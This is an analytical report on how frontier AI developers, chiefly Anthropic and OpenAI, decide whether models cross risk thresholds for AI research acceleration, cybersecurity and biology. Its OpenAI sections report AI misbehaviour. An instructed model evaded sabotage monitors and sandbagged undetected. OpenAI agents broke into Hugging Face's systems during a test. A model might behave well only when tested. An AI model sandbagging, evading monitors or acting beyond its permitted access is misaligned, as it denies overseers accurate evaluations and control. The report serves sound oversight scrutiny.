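In March 2025, Anthropic divided its thresholds for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. The rewritten policy of February 2026 replaced both with a single threshold and described the acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

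Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic settled on the first meaning and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

When Anthropic surveyed some of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity. Under the looser reading, a critic could have argued that Anthropic had already met its threshold. The stricter reading is better because it measures growth in capabilities, and faster growth gives society less time to prepare. But Anthropic chose that reading after it had the survey results, and an outsider cannot tell whether they influenced the choice.

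By the time Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, it had also dropped the fixed 2018–2024 baseline in favour of the two comparisons in the current test. The new baseline can move, so if more staff or better chips speed up progress before AI contributes much, the threshold requires doubling that faster rate.

### February's survey of 16 employees

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. If it had found otherwise, it would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had dealt with them. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The finding therefore made little difference to what the public learned about misalignment.

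Automated tests could no longer settle whether AI was doubling Anthropic's pace of progress. Anthropic disclosed in its February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tests. On another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that only a score below 0.6 could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. However, the model solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average.

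Anthropic therefore relied heavily on the survey. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools were more than 50% likely to make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. They said the model could not manage an ambiguous task lasting a week and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, a spread so wide that they may not have been measuring the same thing.

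METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. The sample was small, the survey was poorly worded and the possible answers were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. If 15 people answered no and the sixteenth left the question blank, the result would be consistent with as many as 18% of their colleagues disagreeing (a one-sided 95% limit), even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a large staff.

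A bigger survey would have fixed the sample size, but people would still have had difficulty judging how much AI affects their work. In a METR study from early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). METR still regards surveys as a useful complement to other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint about a later Anthropic survey, asking what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. It also suggests that Anthropic publish estimates from key individuals such as Jared Kaplan, with a precise definition of what they are estimating. That would be more useful than another survey average, because Kaplan helps make the determination.

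METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including the internal tests and the survey.

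METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Asking whether a model can replace a junior researcher is a reasonable way to approach the replacement test, but it is little help with the acceleration test, which a company could pass while every researcher still had a job. On acceleration, Anthropic's Risk Report gave only a low-confidence best estimate that progress had been "relatively steady over the last year or so".

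### "Less than a factor of 2"

By August, the acceleration test had become the most important one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic again judged that it had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than before. AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

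The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. According to Zinner, it also believed that its models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trends going since then. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these causes apart, because the trend line looks the same if extra computing power speeds up progress one year and AI assistance replaces its effect the next.

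The unredacted version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used this version's figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

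In the policy's example, progressing at 1.97 times the normal rate instead of 2 would mean a 76-fold increase in effective compute in a year (9 to the power of 1.97) instead of an 81-fold one. No existing benchmark can reliably distinguish between these. Anthropic's public statement that the acceleration was "by less than a factor of 2" was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that wording would not seem to have revealed anything confidential.

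In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by that date, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

The verdict then depended on the standard of proof. Under the rule-out standard that Anthropic used until February 2026, a plausible crossing of the threshold would have been enough for a positive finding. Changing the standard probably delayed that finding by about three months.

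### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had also been studying how fast Anthropic was progressing. From August 12 to October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could see scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

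The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Including unreleased models affected this estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) acknowledges that the results from public models alone could be explained by one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress at Anthropic. The internal models' scores did not fit that explanation. Outsiders relying on released models would have seen the change later.

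The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the 1.9 figure, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models, and they cover well-specified tasks, so they may not reflect ability at messier work.

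METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably played a part in late 2025.

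If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times the old rate, depending on how the increase is divided up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This would fail a test that required AI to double the pace by itself, but an 80% share would easily satisfy Anthropic's test, which requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

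METR's findings also explain why Anthropic could be close to meeting the acceleration test but far from meeting the replacement test. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. Most of the gain presumably still came from people working faster with AI's help.

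### The evidence METR could not publish

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

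Anthropic has a fair reason for some of these redactions. A detailed account of which research methods had become more productive could help a rival speed up too, which would defeat part of the purpose of measuring the danger. But the redactions also remove the evidence a reader needs to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, but outsiders cannot examine the analysis behind that finding.

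Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that its full case was stronger than the benchmark figures, which were the only part it was allowed to make public. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence could have made METR more confident without settling the matter.

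METR disclosed other limits of the study. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

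Even if all its evidence had been public, METR could not have shown beyond doubt that Anthropic had doubled its pace, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2 and the central estimate is slightly below 2. A rough guess from the shape of the interval is that there was about a two in five chance that the measured pace was above 2.

The choice of baseline adds to the doubt. Suppose that non-AI factors alone had lifted progress to 1.2 times the earlier rate in late 2025. If that period counted as the best Anthropic had done without AI, doubling it would take 2.4 times the earlier rate, and 1.9 would fall well short. A brief speedup might not count, since the policy requires at least three generations of models, but it does not define a generation.

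In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study and had not seen the unredacted report. She based her view on METR's public findings and the text of Anthropic's policy, and stressed that it was a personal opinion. The view is easier to defend if it rests partly on the word "expect" in the policy, because with a measured rate of 1.9, Anthropic needed to expect only about 5% more to reach 2.

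### From "may imminently" to "met"

Anthropic's position changed across successive versions of the prospectus for its planned share sale, a document for which a company can be legally liable. In the original filing, on October 26, it said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the first amendment, on November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards.

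Zinner, who compared the versions, does not say which past episode Anthropic meant. The February Risk Report is an obvious candidate. At the time, Anthropic described progress as fairly steady, but METR later measured a faster rate starting in October 2025, four months before the report.

Mowshowitz cites estimates from two other Anthropic publications. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a card for one of the smaller Haiku models gave about 1.7. These estimates may not all measure quite the same thing, but none of them suggested that the company was comfortably below the threshold.

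In the second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed the sentence saying that it had designated no models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could have missed the determination.

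Anthropic's system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The two documents address different questions, so they do not contradict each other.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic judged | Main question | Verdict |
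|---|---|---|---|
| February 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Can it do all the work of an entry-level researcher? | No, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| February Risk Report | Its models at the time | Can they automate or dramatically accelerate research? | Not met |
| August Risk Report | Its models and research pace up to mid-July | Has progress doubled because of AI? | Not met, with less confidence |
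| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Does this model meet the threshold? | Not met, but uncertain |
| November 10 | Its overall pace and future models | Does it observe or expect a doubling? | Met, on expectations |

### How observed and expected progress can differ

A company can expect to double its pace before it has measured a doubling, because measurements of progress lag behind the research. Researchers have to develop a method, use it to train a model and test that model before they can add a point to the graph. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

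Averaging adds to the delay. Suppose a company progresses at 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 times its old rate over four quarters. Its average for the year is 1.85, so someone looking only at the annual trend would conclude that it has not doubled its pace, even though it did so in the third quarter and is still speeding up. If it has good reason to expect 2.6 in the next quarter, a rule based on expectations would already apply, but one based on the annual average would not.

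The argument for counting expectations is that protections such as comprehensive monitoring take time to build. If Anthropic waits for a benchmark to confirm the trend, the work that most needs monitoring may already be over. If the expectation turns out to be wrong, the company will have done some security and oversight work, most of which it would want anyway.

But an outsider can check a forecast only by seeing what it is based on, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's assessment. Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It could also reverse the finding by revising its forecast, even if no public measurement had changed.

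Even specialists have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company that waited for confident forecasts from them would have acted later than one that watched its measurements.

Anthropic's determination was reasonable on the public evidence. Its measured pace was already close to double, METR attributed most of the gain to AI, and nobody had identified an obstacle to further acceleration. The determination would have been much more questionable if Anthropic had been moving at 1.3 times its old pace and had predicted a sudden leap. The public cannot judge whether the determination should have come earlier, for example in August, when the company already thought it had plausibly exceeded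 a factor of 2.

### What the finding required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its policy sets out five things that the company will do, without giving dates for them in the threshold itself:

- complete its "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers;
- collect records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude;
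- assess its models' goals and behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by testing whether its own audits can detect problems;
- become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together;
- publish its progress and important findings in Risk Reports, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

Some of this was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the planned security projects by April and met its bug bounty goal in October. The records are probably the most important new safeguard for this danger. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that as AI does more of the research, the company may lose sight of processes that then become hard for any person or group to understand and control.

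Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even top-tier states could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that its controls would keep malicious insiders, including its chief executive, from doing much harm. Some of the evidence may come from AI systems able to deceive, so the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated that evidence.

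Anthropic's promise to delay work if it is clearly ahead of its rivals is unlikely to apply, because OpenAI had announced two months earlier that AI was doing a growing share of its research. METR's study covered only one company, so it can't show which company is ahead.

The November finding also fits awkwardly with the rule on outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. The rule applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold. In November it concluded that the company had met the threshold because of future models, but that Mythos 5.2 had not. Read literally, the rule might not apply to a report covering only Mythos 5.2 and weaker models. The list of plans suggests that it would, because it calls for outside review once the threshold has been met, without mentioning a particular model. Requiring review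 fits the rule's purpose better, since a company's acceleration does not depend on any single model.

The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, six months after the last one. In the meantime, Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and what the finding implied, and it promised to publish more on its acceleration. Its answer may be harder to check than before, because evaluators need ever longer and harder tasks to detect further improvement, and people to attempt them for comparison. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models could now manage tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

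The pause on general releases that Amodei announced ten days later was not among Anthropic's five plans for the threshold.

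## Risk ratings by advisory groups and executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's chief executive and RSO rate its models themselves, using a staff report. OpenAI puts its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) between the testers and the chief executive. The SAG's rules come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. That version still appears to be in force, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

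### What the Safety Advisory Group receives and recommends

The procedure covers every leading model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant agents that it uses only in-house. The SAG decides doubtful cases. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that might affect how to interpret them. The SAG can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

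OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, evidence of how well those protections work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest improvements. OpenAI wants these suggestions to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it expects the SAG to consider the launch as well as safety.

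The chief executive or a designee, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", then decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. It could therefore decline to renew the term of a member who kept opposing launches. The board's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, but the procedure doesn't require its approval.

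OpenAI keeps an internal record of the SAG's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. The company has promised to publish its reasoning for major releases but not the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

### What High and Critical require

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model rated High significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route. A model rated Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

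OpenAI's requirements for a model rated High depend on the field. For AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity, it requires both, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that is good at hacking could break through the company's monitoring.

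OpenAI requires a halt at Critical until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard, but it didn't write that standard in 2025. Its examples of adequate safeguards cover only High, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It does not appear to have published an update before Astra reached that level. Outsiders can therefore read what OpenAI did to protect Astra, but they have no earlier standard to compare it with.

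*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, had made a similar complaint about the whole framework. It praised the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how much assurance the safeguards must give, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, since OpenAI itself decides when safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's board and trustees must approve any decision in which a similar argument plays a major role, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule.

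### August 2026: unable to rule out Critical

OpenAI had slowed some work on Astra before it suspected that the model was Critical. During an earlier cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its training systems.

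On the night of August 6, after several days of new test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day. OpenAI then set stricter security requirements for internal work on Astra, including isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. Any work that did not yet meet them had to pause. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to Astra's training and testing, with staff ready to interrupt dangerous activity.

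OpenAI paused only certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra, until it had set a higher bar for their security. The framework probably did not require more at that stage, because it requires a halt only when a model has reached Critical. A model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development. OpenAI restarted the main run on August 28 and announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

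If OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by August 28 and the SAG reached its finding after that, the requirement to halt development never applied. If the SAG reached its finding earlier, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI has published the date of its announcement but not the date of the SAG's finding, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

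### The evidence for the September finding

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

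OpenAI did not specify which criterion Astra met. Its one-sentence summary of the finding closely follows the first.

Some of the most impressive scores are weak evidence of capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

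The table gives results from four other sets of tests. The security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | 99.2% | 68.7% | Working out how a program functions without its source code, with four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Breaking software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems |
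| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware |
| CyScenarioBench | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Completing long attacks with many steps, at least once |

OpenAI's own experts ran the tests closest to the first criterion. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the defences in the public version and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.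 OpenAI withheld the names of both products because their makers might not have fixed the flaws.

### Does "many hardened systems" fit the results?

The main objection to the finding is that it is based on only two systems, a browser and an operating system. Irregular's tests add some breadth, since Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the word "hardened" appears in both of OpenAI's criteria.

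Irregular's difficulty levels are puzzling too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, so Hard was apparently no harder for it than Medium. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. These were probably harder for Astra than the Hard ones, because with a 39% chance of solving each, it would have failed all seven only about 3% of the time (0.61⁷).

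Still, OpenAI's finding was reasonable. Browsers and operating systems are among the software that attackers most want to break, and one attack on a widely used browser can reach a huge number of machines. OpenAI also treats every test result as a lower bound on capability, and Irregular's failures don't negate the successes that OpenAI's experts saw. OpenAI arguably inferred that Astra could defeat "many" hardened systems after showing that it could defeat some. That inference would be too loose to justify relaxing safeguards, but OpenAI used it to strengthen them.

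### The second verdict: safe enough to release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after it first announced its suspicion. According to the system card, the internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report but left out details that might help attackers.

OpenAI's scenarios for malicious use included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars.

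The evidence that Astra resists malicious users is fairly strong. It refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has further layers of filters in addition to these refusals. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks that would unlock its dangerous abilities and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search, which had access to the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks, and the company put fixes in place for them.

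OpenAI also restricted access. Vetted security professionals in its Daybreak Blue programme get fewer refusals. With that access, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 2.4% without it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

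The case that Astra won't cause harm by itself is less secure. It rests partly on Astra's behaviour in tests. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting target outside them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never tried. The case also rests on a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. The monitor runs alongside Astra, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

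Astra is also better than its predecessor at hiding things from monitors. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to carry out some kinds of sabotage. Monitors that saw both Astra's actions and its written reasoning did better than those that saw only the reasoning, and they caught every attack in one test. The Preparedness Framework requires the case for a Critical model's safeguards to hold up against any ability to undermine them that testers discover. OpenAI's main answer is that Astra seldom tries to break rules unless instructed. The verdict therefore depends heavily on alignment tests, and a model that recognised those tests could behave well only while being tested.

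### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

Three months after the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that bears more directly on the second criterion. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model must find its own way into and through. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists had reviewed the network's security and that nobody had deliberately planted a weakness.

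AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. AISI saw the results as a sign of rapid progress since April 2026, when it reported that a model had for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

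The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Switching off the safeguards is appropriate for a capability rating, though it means the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with Astra. The other two conditions are limitations of the test, because a security team might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off, and the extra access may have let the models skip a difficult step.

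The test also used only one network. Eleven successes in 11 runs suggest that GPT-6 Astra would succeed at least 76% of the time on Zero Energy (a one-sided 95% limit), but they provide little evidence of how it would do against a company with different software. AISI's result still makes the September finding considerably more convincing than OpenAI's evidence alone, because a government body designed the range and ran the test, and the older model's failures show that the range was not trivial.

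### Biology: High as a precaution since 2025

OpenAI had used the same approach in biology a year earlier, but never reached a firm finding. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold and described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

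OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, describes this practice in general terms. The company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". According to the framework, a low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it.

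The Astra system card shows that little had changed by September 2026. Its summary says OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology and chemistry, but the detailed section concludes more cautiously that OpenAI should "precautionarily" treat the model as High and that further laboratory studies might change this. OpenAI has therefore not confirmed the 2025 rating, at least for the general ability that the threshold describes.

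Astra passed OpenAI's mark on three of the four tests for High, but two of those three may now be too easy to be informative. Astra's pass on one of them also depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so Astra would have reached the mark only if it knew the answers to at least ten of the 16 questions it refused. Counting every refusal as correct is a sensible way to avoid underrating a model, but it gives an upper limit on the model's ability, so it can't confirm that Astra reached the mark.

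Question-and-answer tests have a more basic weakness. The threshold is about whether a novice could actually make a weapon, and a laboratory uplift trial would test that better than written questions do. Such trials are slow and expensive, and OpenAI already applies High safeguards, so it has little reason to hurry. In cybersecurity, by contrast, experts could watch Astra break a real product within two days.

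Astra was not rated Critical in biology. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design and prediction, three of them new and based on unpublished experimental data, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and said it was difficult to set them for the new tests.

### Below High in AI self-improvement

OpenAI also decided that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Astra fixed about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve, but OpenAI judged this result to be below the High threshold.

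Three days after publishing this rating, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. The two decisions are compatible, because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. But they are close enough that the difference needs explaining, and the bug-fixing score alone doesn't explain it.

Negative findings like this one also depend on the model performing as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous topics and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It did not report that Astra had done so without being told to. A model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake breaking into a browser, so the Critical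 finding in cybersecurity is more reliable than the finding that Astra is below High in self-improvement.

### How Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI decide

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level, which a model should reach before the level itself. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, reaching an alert threshold leads to a response plan, which company bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve. If a model reaches the capability level, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. In 2025, Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level but not the level itself, and published this in the model card. This is more informative than "not reached" alone, because readers learn that a later model may well reach the level.

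Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, influenced the criteria that OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. Meta starts from specific catastrophic scenarios and asks how much a model would contribute to them. It rates a model Critical, and stops developing it, if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this threshold hard to meet, because a model does not qualify if another available tool offers the same help. Meta rates a model High if it would help significantly but not enough to enable the scenario, and does not release it until the risk has been reduced. Senior managers decide the rating after considering internal and external research. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it concluded in the model card that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks.

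xAI, the developer of Grok, relied more on numbers in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework. One of its limits was that a model must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, and xAI reported that Grok 4 was under it. Outsiders can check a rule like this easily, but it measures how a model behaves rather than what it could do, and a model that lies 45% of the time would pass.

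| Company | Who decides | Standard of proof | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The SAG assesses; the chief executive or a designee has the final say | Judgment based on all the evidence, sometimes with a rule-out approach | Rating, test results and a summary of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Company councils review the response plan and safety case | Tests with an early alert, then further assessment | Whether a model tripped an alert or reached a level |
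| Meta | Senior managers | Judgment about a model's contribution to specific catastrophes | Conclusions in model cards |
| xAI | Named staff are responsible for particular risks | Numerical limits on some kinds of behaviour | Scores in model cards |

The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks. Of the four companies' procedures, OpenAI's gives the most detail about who advises and who decides, and Google DeepMind's has the clearest intermediate verdict. At all four companies, the people who make the final decision work for the developer.

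## Conflicts of interest in judging one's own system

People who work for a developer have a stake in how its model is rated, which can bias them towards either a low or a high rating. A high rating can bring prestige, investment or political influence. It can also bring expensive safeguards, delay or limits on sales, which is why critics usually assume that they will prefer a low one.

### How a high rating can pay

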